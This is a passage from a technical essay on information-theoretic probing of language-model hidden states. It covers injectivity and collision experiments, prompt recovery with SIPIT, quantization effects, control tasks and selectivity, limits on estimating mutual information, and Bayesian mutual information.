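| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

All of these are far above the paper's collision threshold of $10^{-6}$. The distances grow with depth, which the paper takes as a sign that deeper layers sharpen the distinctions between prompts. Von Strauss's measurements suggest a simpler explanation. In the Llama and Qwen models he tested, the vectors themselves get longer with depth, and the distances stayed roughly constant from layer to layer once he divided them by the average vector length.

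He also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and measured how far apart its vectors for different prompts were during training. For the worst-separated 1% of prompts, the distance to the nearest neighbour stayed at about 0.2 times the average vector length. If training tended to merge the vectors of different texts, this distance should have fallen.

In another experiment, closer to the worry about "Paris", Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 random 50-token passages from Wikipedia and ended each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token is "dog" every time, so predicting it requires no information about the passage. The closest two final vectors were still 6.2 apart in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.5 apart in Mistral-7B. These models evidently keep much information that isn't needed to predict the next token.

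The absence of collisions among 5 billion pairs is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a language had a trillion equally likely prompts, and each shared its vector with exactly one other. Every prompt would collide with another, yet a random pair would collide only about once in a trillion times, so 5 billion pairs would most likely contain no collisions. The loss of information depends on how often a prompt shares its vector with any other prompt in the language, and a random sample will rarely contain both.

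In a more systematic search, Nikolaou and colleagues took the 10 prompts with the closest vectors and added every token of the vocabulary to each in turn. They compared all the resulting vectors and again found no collision in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3-1B. They report over 343 billion pairs per model. That fits Gemma, whose vocabulary yields over 34 billion pairs for each prompt, but GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would yield only about 12.6 billion pairs across all 10 prompts.

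Within each prompt, these pairs differ only in their last token, so the search doesn't test whether the last vector can still reflect a small change hundreds of tokens earlier. It is the right test for the whole-layer state, though. If two different prompts of equal length had the same whole-layer state, their vectors would match at the first position where their tokens differ. The tokens before that position are the same, and in a left-to-right model the tokens after it don't affect its vector, so two different tokens after the same beginning would have produced the same vector. If that never happens, no two prompts have the same whole-layer state. The search covered only 10 beginnings, but it checked every possible next token for each.

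### Recovering the text

The same reasoning gives a method, which Nikolaou and colleagues call SIPIT, for recovering a prompt from its whole-layer state. At the first position, the algorithm runs the model on one candidate token after another until the computed vector matches the observed one. It keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position, running each candidate after the tokens it has already recovered. For a prompt of 20 tokens in GPT-2, this takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million, rather than the $50{,}257^{20}$ needed to try every possible prompt.

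To reduce the number of trials, the algorithm replaces the unknown token's embedding with an adjustable vector and computes how to change that vector to move the model's output towards the observed one. It then tests the tokens whose embeddings are closest to the adjusted vector first.

SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the vectors of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything but took about 140 times as long. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so recovery did not require meaningful text. With Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered all of 50 ten-token prompts after testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

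A hundred successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. If 3% of sentences shared their whole-layer state with another sentence, the loss of information about a set of 16 tags would be at most 0.12 bits, by the bound from the collision rate. However, SIPIT needs the vectors at all positions. The theorem implies that the last vector alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from that vector to future work. Their experiments therefore support the uniqueness of whole-layer states much more directly than that of single vectors.

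A method's failures can also be informative. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* describes a search on GPT-2 Small that adjusts a continuous vector for many steps, then chooses a token from the candidates nearest to the result. With 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per position, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts from web text exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. The abstract attributes the gain to the wider choice of candidates, but doubling the steps alone raised the figure to about 84%.

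The remaining errors occurred because the search missed the right token, typically a common function word whose embedding has many close neighbours. They were not collisions, since in a collision the wrong token would reproduce the observed vector as well as the right one. The total mismatch between computed and observed vectors was around $10^{-11}$ when the search recovered a prompt correctly, but after a wrong choice it was about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the prompt. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts on which the paper compared the two methods, and was at least 27 times faster.

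### More possible prompts than vectors

Everything so far either treats vectors as lists of real numbers or tests a limited set of prompts. But computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so when prompts are long enough, some different prompts must produce the same vector.

Llama-3.1-8B has vectors of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes each, a vector takes up 65,536 bits, so at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different vectors exist. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and choosing one of them takes $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 16.97$ bits. The number of prompts of length $n$ therefore exceeds the number of vectors once

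$$16.97\,n > 65{,}536, \qquad \text{that is, for } n \text{ above roughly } 3{,}860.$$

Beyond that length, some prompts must share their last vector, whatever the model's weights are. The model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens, and telling apart all prompts of that length would take about 2.2 million bits. At full length, then, almost every string of tokens has the same last vector as some other string. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes exact arithmetic.

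Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, and real text is far more predictable. If real text carried 3 bits per token (an illustrative figure), 65,536 bits would be enough for typical texts of up to about 21,800 tokens. Longer texts would exceed the capacity of a single vector even if the network used every bit.

Collisions among texts people have written could still be extremely rare. A trillion documents form about $2^{79}$ pairs. If their vectors were spread evenly over just $2^{150}$ of the available values, the chance of even one collision would be less than one in $10^{21}$. But the even spread is an assumption about where the network's vectors fall, as was the 2020 comparison with Gaussian draws. Mutual information also depends on the true distribution of texts, which gives some probability to texts nobody has written yet.

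Most probing experiments are far from this limit. A 40-token sentence takes at most 679 bits to encode. Each vector in the smaller BERT model has 768 numbers, which hold 12,288 bits at two bytes each. The model's longest input, 512 tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,500, takes only about 7,600 bits, so there are more than enough possible vectors for every input to have its own.

Limited capacity also doesn't force two prompts to share the same whole-layer state, however long the prompts are. A prompt of $n$ tokens has $n$ vectors, so in Llama each added token increases the capacity by 65,536 bits but increases the number of bits needed to tell prompts apart by only 17. Each new vector only has to distinguish the possible tokens at its own position among prompts with the same beginning, as the argument about the first differing token shows.

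Single vectors first have trouble keeping inputs distinct when prompts are long and repetitive. Suppose the repeated "no" prompt now begins with a start token, and a layer's attention spreads evenly over the whole prompt. The start token's share of the average is $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ repetitions, and one more repetition changes that share by about $1/n^2$. With 10,000 repetitions, the change is about one part in 100 million. Bfloat16, a two-byte format common in language models, keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so the chance that at least one of 4,096 coordinates rounds differently is about 1%. An attention head that concentrated on the start token could preserve the difference over more repetitions, but a network may not have learned such a head.

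Von Strauss looked for collisions under realistic rounding by running Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters in bfloat16. He used ordinary prompts from film reviews and web pages, and counted two vectors as colliding only if they were identical bit for bit. He found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some pairs of vectors lay within 0.01 of each other in the early layers, but none did from the middle of the network onwards.

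He also varied the length from 16 to 512 tokens and estimated how far the last vector moves per differing token, in the pairs where it moves least. This figure fell as prompts got longer. He interprets this as a sign that longer prompts bring the model closer to giving different texts the same vector. Much of the fall may come from the measure itself. Two unrelated texts differ at nearly every position, so doubling their length roughly doubles the number of differing tokens and halves the movement per token, even if the vectors stay equally far apart. The distance between nearest neighbours, relative to vector length, was fairly stable. Even the longest prompts, at 512 tokens, were well short of the lengths at which collisions become unavoidable.

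### Coarser rounding

To save memory, developers often store a model's weights in 8 or even 4 bits. The theorem doesn't apply to these rounded weights, because they no longer come from a distribution with a density. Nikolaou and colleagues still found no collisions in three models with rounded weights, and the smallest distances in the last layer even increased. The paper says they more than doubled. That is true with 8-bit weights, but with 4-bit weights only Phi-4-mini's distance more than doubled, while Llama's grew by 79% and Mistral's by 54%. The paper also gives two different smallest distances for Llama at full precision, 0.620 and 1.274, so the exact ratios aren't very reliable.

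Rounding a network's vectors merges all those that fall into the same cell of a grid. Rounding its weights changes the function but doesn't directly merge its outputs, because the network still computes its vectors in fine-grained numbers. Von Strauss saved vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and rounded the copies without changing the model. He found no collisions at 8 bits per coordinate, but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

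These collisions occur even though the vectors have enough capacity to keep the prompts distinct. Even at 4 bits per coordinate, a vector has 16,384 bits, and a 512-token prompt needs at most about 8,700. The rounding leaves most of that capacity unused because it spaces its levels evenly between plus and minus the largest magnitude that occurs anywhere in the layer. A few extreme coordinates therefore widen the steps, and every coordinate smaller in magnitude than a fifteenth of the maximum becomes zero. Von Strauss notes that outliers may have this effect and that a separate scale for each coordinate could reduce it.

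He also derives a safe step size. If the closest two vectors are a distance $m$ apart and have $d$ coordinates, rounding to multiples of $\delta$ moves each vector by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Two vectors can meet only if these movements together cover the distance between them, so no collision occurs as long as

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt d}.$$

For Llama's 4,096 coordinates, the rounding step must be less than 1/64 of the smallest distance $m$. According to von Strauss, 8-bit rounding meets this condition in every layer, and 4-bit rounding violates it in the deeper layers, where the collisions appear. The agreement is slightly loose because he takes $m$ from the worst-separated 1% of prompts rather than the single closest pair.

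Rounding vectors this coarsely before training probes on them would lose some information, though how much depends on which texts merge into the same vector. In full precision, the closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected in Llama and Mistral were pieces of Python code that differed only in a few line breaks at the end. Merging two such texts would erase the number of line breaks but leave the part of speech of every earlier word as predictable as before.

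## Why do probe scores differ if the information does not?

Two probes trained on different layers rarely get the same score, even if the layers have the same mutual information with the tags. The derivation of the lower bound explains why. Rearranged, it becomes

$$\underbrace{H(T) - H_q(T\mid R)}_{\text{score}} \;=\; I(T;R) \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_r\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid r)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid r)\big)\right]}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

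A probe's score in bits is the true information minus the probe's estimation error. If two representations both determine the sentence, the true information is the same for both, so any difference between their scores comes from differences in estimation error, apart from chance variation in the test data. The error depends on the probe and its training data. It also depends on the representation, because some arrangements of vectors make the tags easier to learn than others.

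### Control functions and gain

Much of a probe's accuracy comes from the word type alone, so Pimentel and colleagues compared their scores with a baseline that includes the word but not its context. They define a *control function* $\mathbf{c}$ as a function that removes something from a representation. The *gain* is the information about the property that this removes:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R)).$$

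The gain is never negative, by the data-processing inequality. It equals $I(T;R\mid \mathbf{c}(R))$, by the chain rule, which is the information about $T$ that the full representation $R$ adds when the reduced one, $\mathbf{c}(R)$, is already known.

The control functions remove context in two steps. The first step maps a token vector back to its word type, which is possible in principle if no two tokens share a vector. The second looks the word up in a table with one fixed vector per word. In practice the experimenter can skip the first step because she knows which word she fed in.

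Suppose the table gives every word its own vector, and every token vector determines its sentence. The gain is then

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;S) - I(T;W) = I(T;S\mid W),$$

and $R$ has dropped out of the formula. With perfect probes, the gain would therefore measure how much context matters in the language (half a bit in the toy example), whatever the network.

Real experiments use two imperfect probes, $q_1$ on the representation and $q_2$ on the baseline, and estimate the gain from the difference between their cross-entropies:

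$$\hat{\mathcal{G}} = H_{q_2}(T\mid \mathbf{c}(R)) - H_{q_1}(T\mid R) = \mathcal{G} + \mathrm{KL}_2 - \mathrm{KL}_1,$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_1$ and $\mathrm{KL}_2$ are the two probes' expected errors. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on a conditional entropy, but the difference between two upper bounds doesn't bound anything. The estimate is too low whenever the probe on $R$ has the larger error, and it can even be negative.

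### Eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT, which was trained on text in many languages. For each estimate, they again kept the best of 50 MLPs. One baseline used fastText, a collection of word-type vectors learned from large amounts of text, partly from the letter sequences inside words. Another gave each word a fixed random vector. The table shows the cross-entropy in bits on test data for each kind of vector. The gains are calculated from unrounded figures.

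| Language | Training words | BERT | fastText | Random codes | Estimated gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.27 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 0.14 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.86 | −0.00 |
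| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.68 | −0.03 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.83 | −0.06 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.41 | −0.11 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.81 | −0.13 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and its estimated gain in Turkish was −0.13 bits. If BERT's Turkish vectors determine the word, they have at least as much information about the tag as fastText's do, so the true gain can't be negative. Sampling noise aside, the BERT probe's error must then exceed the fastText probe's by at least 0.13 bits. The fastText probe's lower bound of 2.80 bits also holds for BERT's vectors under this assumption, and is a better estimate of their information than the 2.67 bits from BERT's own probe.

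As long as no two words share a vector, the fastText and random-code baselines both identify the word, so both contain exactly $I(T;W)$ bits about the tag. Yet in English the fastText probe had a cross-entropy of 0.39 bits and the random-code probe 0.72. Since the information is the same, the 0.33-bit difference must come from estimation error.

Words missing from the training data explain much of this error. Suppose "quickly" is missing. Its random code still identifies it, but nothing in the probe's training connects that code with any tag, so the probe can do little better than guess a common tag. FastText places "quickly" near other words that end in "-ly", so a probe that has learned their tags will probably tag it correctly. Mutual information doesn't reflect this advantage because it is defined as if we already knew how every word in the language behaves. Pimentel and colleagues also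 tried adjusting the codes while training the probe. In English this lowered the cross-entropy only from 0.72 to 0.64 bits, presumably because training can't improve the code of a word that never appears in the training data.

The 0.16-bit English gain of BERT over fastText may mix real information from context with a difference in error. We can roughly bound the true gain. Counting how often each word takes each tag in the English treebank gives an estimate of 0.26 bits for $H(T\mid W)$, which is probably too low because many words are too rare to appear with all their tags. The fastText probe gives an upper bound of 0.39 bits on the same quantity, and the BERT probe gives an upper bound of 0.23 bits on the entropy that remains once the context is known. The true gain is therefore between roughly 0.03 and 0.39 bits.

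In a second task, the probe received the vectors of a word and its grammatical head and predicted the relation between them, such as subject or object. Context matters more here, and BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages. The largest gain was in English, where the cross-entropy fell from 1.00 to 0.45 bits. Pimentel and colleagues describe this as at most 12% more information than the baseline, but the 12% is the gain as a share of the labels' entropy of 4.48 bits. The same gain is 55% of the fastText probe's cross-entropy. The true gain could also be larger than the estimate. If BERT's vectors left no uncertainty about the relation, the gain could be up to 1.00 bits, or 22% of the entropy.

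### Did the probe just learn the task?

A probe on random codes has to learn each word's tag separately. Hewitt and Liang used control tasks, which give each word type a random tag, to measure how well a probe can do this. They drew the tags so that each was about as common as in real text, and defined *selectivity* as a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe and the MLP had nearly equal accuracy on real tags, but the linear probe predicted 71.2% of the random tags correctly and the MLP 92.8%, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's 0.1-point advantage on real tags may reflect its greater capacity rather than anything about ELMo. This MLP had 1,000 hidden units. An MLP with 10 hidden units was almost as accurate on real tags, at 97.2%, and had a selectivity of 16.6. Dropout,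 the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

The probes also made different kinds of mistakes. The MLP often tagged singular names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP had found one cue for names and another for plurals and combined them itself. If so, its output is misleading about the distinctions ELMo makes. But the MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment".

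Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need baselines but objected to using the control task as one. It gives each word a single tag, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the task has none of the ambiguity that makes context useful. The best possible probe for it is a lookup table that stores the label of every training word and guesses the most common label for the rest. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorising, since people also have to memorise words to learn a language. As for the misread plurals, they replied that the more accurate probe should make fewer misleading errors overall.

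Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's question. They point out that a probe's cross-entropy can be low either because $I(T;R)$ is high or because the divergence is low. They interpret the first as a sign that the representation is rich in information and the second as a sign that the probe has learned the task.

The arithmetic is right, but the interpretation is problematic for injective networks. $I(T;R)$ is the same for all of them, so every improvement in cross-entropy would count as the probe's learning and none as the representation's merit. But a low divergence also depends on the representation. The fastText and random-code probes came from the same family and were trained on the same words, yet their errors differed by 0.33 bits because they received different vectors. The error term therefore combines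 the effects that Hewitt and Liang want to separate, those of the representation and those of the probe.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent ways of choosing a probe. Their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. But a control label $C$ is a function of the word type, and if the representation determines the word type, it determines $C$ as well. Then $H(C\mid R)$ is zero, and the cross-entropy on the control task consists entirely of estimation error. If we measure selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, it becomes

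$$H_q(C\mid R) - H_q(T\mid R) = \mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T - H(T\mid R).$$

The last term is the same for every injective representation of the sentence. Selectivity therefore compares two errors, and a high value means that arbitrary labels are harder to learn from these vectors than real tags. This depends on both the vectors and the probe, and mutual information can't measure it.

Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT using more than 10,000 settings and concluded that selectivity and gain highly agree. The rank correlations between the two criteria were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They consider these correlations high because they match those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of each criterion, but those were also below 0.18. With correlations this close to zero, a probe's rank on one criterion barely predicts its rank on the other.

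*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption of independence on empirical grounds. It replaces the separate probe with a learned prompt to the language model. This method got 74.48% of the random tags right, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although a different test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the belief that a representation can't encode random labels.

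Selectivity can also be negative. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used linear probes to measure it throughout the training of two language models. For the length of a word's grammatical dependency and its depth in the parse tree, the probes always did better on random labels than on real ones. Word identity was easy to read from the vectors, and these two properties depend more on context. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, which suggests that changes in selectivity for one task are easier to interpret than its absolute level.

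A control task tests for one shortcut, which isn't always word identity. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it reach the answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. They therefore trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat these controls, so they had detected more than position.

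Hewitt and Liang did not dispute the theorem. They wrote in 2019 that, with enough data, a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from a lossless encoding. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract, and that many users of simple probes had this in mind. The disagreement is about what a probe should measure. Anyone measuring how easily the tags can be learned has to specify the learner.

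### How a middle layer can score highest

In many networks, the accuracy of linear probes rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle and then falls. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which implies that the true information in a whole-layer state cannot rise with depth. A probe's score is the true information minus the probe's error, and the error can fall faster than the information does. Suppose three successive layers have 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8 bits of information about a property, and a linear probe's errors are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.9 bits. The scores are then 2.0, 2.5 and 1.9 bits, with a peak at the middle layer.

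In *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) tested this explanation on XLS-R, a 24-layer speech model. They trained linear probes to identify which of 76 words a recording contained, and the estimated information peaked in the middle layers. They then treated all the layers above a given layer as part of the probe and trained them too. This larger probe gave higher estimates than the linear one, so the later layers still contained word information that the linear probe missed. Its estimates dropped steeply near the top of the network, where few layers remained to train. An MLP probe gave estimates between the two.

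The shape of the curve also depended on the task. When Choi and colleagues trained linear probes to identify phonemes, no peak appeared. The peak for word recognition faded when they made that task easier by dropping rarer words, although the speech model stayed the same.

The inequality doesn't apply to their linear probes, which read an average of the vectors over time. The average at layer 12 isn't a function of the average at layer 11, so the true information in these averages could also rise with depth. The larger probe's high estimates show that the later layers had lost little information, so such a rise is unlikely to explain the whole curve.

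Choi and colleagues propose the margin between classes as a measure of how good a representation is. If two equally common classes are linearly separable, and a probe scores the correct class at least $d$ above the wrong one, its surprise is at most

$$\ln(1+e^{-d}) < e^{-d} \text{ nats},$$

where a *nat* is about 1.44 bits. So a larger margin does mean a smaller error. But multiplying the probe's weights by 10 also multiplies the margin by 10, without any change to the representation. The margin can therefore rank layers only if one limits the size of the weights.

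The ranking of ELMo's two contextual layers depends on whether we compare accuracy or selectivity. With linear probes, Hewitt and Liang found accuracies of 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but selectivities of 26.0 and 31.4. They suggest that the first layer makes word identity easier to read, which helps a probe on both real and random tags. They also tested an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors. An MLP probe reached 97.1% accuracy on the untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. If both keep their inputs distinct, probes that approach the true information should have similar accuracies. The linear probes still differed widely in selectivity, with 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer.

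In *How Much is Left?* (2026), linear probes on Qwen3-4B predicted how many tokens the model had yet to write in its answer to a mathematics problem. Their errors were high in the early layers, fell through the middle third and then levelled off. If the vectors are unique from the first attention layer onwards, the probes improve after that layer because the information is easier to extract, not because there is more of it. The paper treats the location of the best layers as dependent on the setup.

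Other ways of estimating information have the same problem. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared several estimates on small networks that classify handwritten digits. An estimate based on which units were active rose from about 0.95 bits in the first layer to about 2.0 in the third. An estimate based on distances between the activation vectors stayed at 2.7 to 2.8 bits throughout. A researcher with only the first estimate might conclude that the network builds up information about the digit, when much of it was already present in the first layer in a form that the method did not detect.

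The choice of score matters even when the probe is fixed. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) trained linear probes on five variants of a vision-language model to predict the answers to four-way multiple-choice questions. At one position, every probe's accuracy on the real answers was more than 25 percentage points above its accuracy on random ones. Yet for several of the variants, the probe's cross-entropy exceeded the entropy of the answers, so its lower bound on mutual information was no better than zero. Such a probe picks the right answer fairly often but is too confident when wrong, like the overconfident probe in the "blind" example.

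### How much information can a sample certify?

One might hope to remove the estimation error with a better method or more data. For large amounts of information, McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can do this with a guarantee. They consider any procedure that computes a lower bound on mutual information from $N$ samples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the true distribution. Given at least 50 samples, such a procedure will, with a probability of at least 96%, return a value no higher than

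$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

The proof uses the fact that mutual information can't exceed entropy, so certifying a lot of information also means certifying a lot of entropy. Some distributions, such as those over whole sentences, consist mostly of outcomes so rare that a sample of size $N$ hardly ever contains one of them twice. If we replace these outcomes with a pool whose size is a large multiple of $N^2$, a sample of size $N$ from the pool will probably contain no repeats either, so the two cases look the same. But the entropy in the second case is only about $2\ln N$ plus a constant, so a procedure that has to be right in both cases can't certify more than that.

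This limit does not hinder probing for parts of speech. With the 203,762 English training words, the limit is about 42 bits, well above the tags' entropy of 3.61 bits. The limit matters for information about entire texts. McAllester and Stratos estimated that two news articles about related events share about 120 bits, and certifying this amount would take about $10^{17}$ pairs of articles.

They obtained the 120 bits by training one model to predict an article alone and another to predict it from the related article, then subtracting the second cross-entropy from the first. In a test on artificial data with a true value of 106.3 nats, this method gave 104.2 nats. A popular alternative gave 4.85 nats, because it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of samples it compares at a time. But the subtraction method has no guarantee, since its result, like the estimated gain, is a difference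 between two upper bounds. For randomly shuffled articles, which should share no information, it gave −2.4 bits. When probing for tags, $H(T)$ is easy to estimate accurately from tag frequencies, so subtracting the probe's cross-entropy from it still gives a lower bound on the information, up to sampling error.

The limit also assumes nothing about the distribution, and suitable assumptions can make better estimates possible. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports reliable estimates for variables with 500 dimensions when the dependence between them can be captured in only about 10.

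It can be hard to tell whether a particular estimate is reliable. Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026), in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, examined estimates of what protein language models encode that varied between random seeds. Two of the three alternative estimators they tried gave stable results. They then tested all three on artificial data with a known signal and as many dimensions as the vectors of two other protein models. The estimates were stable across seeds and ranked stronger and weaker signals correctly, but all three estimators substantially underestimated the information.

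## How much can a learner with limited data extract?

A probe's estimation error depends on how many labelled examples it has learned from. Pimentel and colleagues treated this error as a flaw in the measurement, but a year later Pimentel and Cotterell made it part of what they measured. Their quantity is the information available to a learner with only some initial beliefs and limited data, rather than to someone who knows the true distribution.

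### A learner with beliefs

They model the learner as a *Bayesian agent* that considers many possible rules for predicting tags, each with its own parameter setting $\phi$. A prior $\pi(\phi)$ describes how plausible the agent finds each setting before seeing any data. For probing, the agent needs beliefs $q(t\mid\phi)$ about how common each tag is and $q(t\mid r,\phi)$ about the tag of a word with vector $r$.

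After seeing $N$ labelled examples, written $d_N$, the agent uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the settings that predicted those examples well. To predict the next tag, it averages the predictions of all settings according to their new weights:

$$q(t\mid r,d_N) = \int q(t\mid r,\phi)\,\pi(\phi\mid d_N)\,d\phi.$$

This average is the *posterior predictive* belief. The *Bayesian entropy* is the agent's average surprise at the tags it actually meets:

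$$H_A(T\mid d_N) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 q(t\mid d_N).$$

The surprise comes from the agent's belief $q$, but the average uses the true probabilities $p$, so Bayesian entropy is a cross-entropy. With the vector known, the same calculation gives $H_A(T\mid R,d_N)$. *Bayesian mutual information* is the difference:

$$I_A(R\to T\mid d_N) = H_A(T\mid d_N) - H_A(T\mid R,d_N).$$

The arrow shows direction because the quantity is generally not symmetric. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that it is symmetric for every true distribution only if the agent's beliefs in the two directions obey Bayes' rule. A probe doesn't assign probabilities to vectors given tags, so the quantity is defined in only one direction for probing.

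Under this definition, data can add information. An agent that knows nothing about English gives each of 16 tags a probability of 1/16, so its Bayesian entropy is 4 bits per tag. As it counts tags in real text, its Bayesian entropy falls towards the true entropy, which stays at 3.61 bits.

Splitting each cross-entropy into a true entropy and a divergence connects the new measure to the old one:

$$I_A(R\to T\mid d_N) = I(T;R) - \mathrm{KL}_{T\mid R} + \mathrm{KL}_T,$$

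where $\mathrm{KL}_{T\mid R}$ is the expected error of the agent's belief about tags given vectors and $\mathrm{KL}_T$ is the error of its belief about tag frequencies. The second error is tiny once the agent has seen a few thousand words. What remains is the probe's score from the lower bound on mutual information.

The calculation hardly changes, but its interpretation does. In the 2020 experiments on Turkish, the fastText probe beat the BERT probe by 0.13 bits. If BERT's vectors determine the word, that difference had to be estimation error. Interpreted as a difference in Bayesian mutual information, it means that a learner with these probes and 37,769 training words extracts more information from fastText's vectors than from BERT's.

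### When a variable misleads

Shannon's conditional entropy never exceeds the unconditional entropy, so knowing another variable never increases uncertainty on average. But if a learner has wrong beliefs, knowing another variable can make its predictions worse on average. Pimentel and Cotterell illustrate this with two independent variables. For example, if $T$ and $R$ are independent and each has two equally likely values, $I(T;R)$ is zero.

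The agent in the example is biased towards thinking that $T$ and $R$ match. Before seeing any data, it gives each value of $T$ a probability of 1/2, which is correct. Once it knows $R$, it gives the matching value 2/3 and the other 1/3. In fact they match only half the time, so

$$H_A(T\mid R,d_0) = \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac32 + \tfrac12\log_2 3 \approx 1.085 \text{ bits},$$

$$I_A(R\to T\mid d_0) = 1 - 1.085 = -0.085 \text{ bits}.$$

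The agent predicts worse with $R$ than without it, but it can't tell this from its own beliefs. If we average over those beliefs instead of the true probabilities, its uncertainty seems to fall from 1 bit to 0.918, so the agent expects to gain 0.082 bits but loses 0.085. Earlier work in cognitive science defined information by this kind of internal average. Pimentel and Cotterell reject that definition because it has no connection to the true distribution.

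More data can correct the bias. One agent with these initial probabilities counts how often it has seen each value of $T$, adds one to each count, and treats the observed $R$ as one extra sighting of the matching value. After eight examples, four of each value, it gives the matching value a probability of 6/11, and the loss shrinks from 0.085 to 0.006 bits.

### An upper bound and two limits

Bayesian mutual information can also be too high. Suppose that $T$ is again a fair coin and $R$ is independent of it, but the agent believes that heads has a 90% chance until it learns $R$, and a 50% chance afterward. Learning $R$ lowers its average surprise from 1.74 bits to 1. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore 0.74 bits, even though $R$ contains no information about $T$, because the agent started with a bad belief about heads.

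Pimentel and Cotterell give a condition that rules this out. Take the agent's predictions for each value of $R$ and average them over how often the values occur. If the agent's direct belief about $T$ is at least as close to the truth as this average, then

$$I_A(R\to T\mid d_N) \le I(T;R).$$

The proof uses the fact that averaging predictions over $R$ cannot increase their divergence from the truth. The error $\mathrm{KL}_{T\mid R}$ is therefore at least the error of the average prediction, which under the condition is at least $\mathrm{KL}_T$. The coin example violates the condition because the average prediction is exactly right and the direct belief is not. The condition is easy to satisfy when probing for parts of speech, since a learner can estimate the frequencies of a few tags well by counting.

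Two further theorems describe what happens with unlimited data. Pimentel and Cotterell call an agent's beliefs *well-formed* if the true distribution is among the possibilities its prior allows. Under some regularity conditions, the posterior of such an agent concentrates on the true distribution, and its Bayesian mutual information converges to $I(T;R)$. If the true distribution is not among the possibilities, the posterior concentrates on the closest one, and the limit is V-information, the amount by which seeing $R$ lowers the best cross-entropy that predictors from a fixed family can attain.

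The first limit leads to the same conclusion as in 2020. If different sentences have different representations, every well-formed agent eventually reaches $I(T;S)$, whichever network computed the representations. The networks can therefore differ only in how quickly their learning curves rise. These curves can cross, so one representation may be better for a learner with 100 examples and another for a learner with 100,000.

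Strictly, the theorems do not cover the probes that Pimentel and Cotterell trained. The regularity conditions require a single best setting of the parameters, which an MLP does not have, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the function. The probe's predictions could still converge even though its parameters don't, and only the predictions matter for probing.

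### A function that helps

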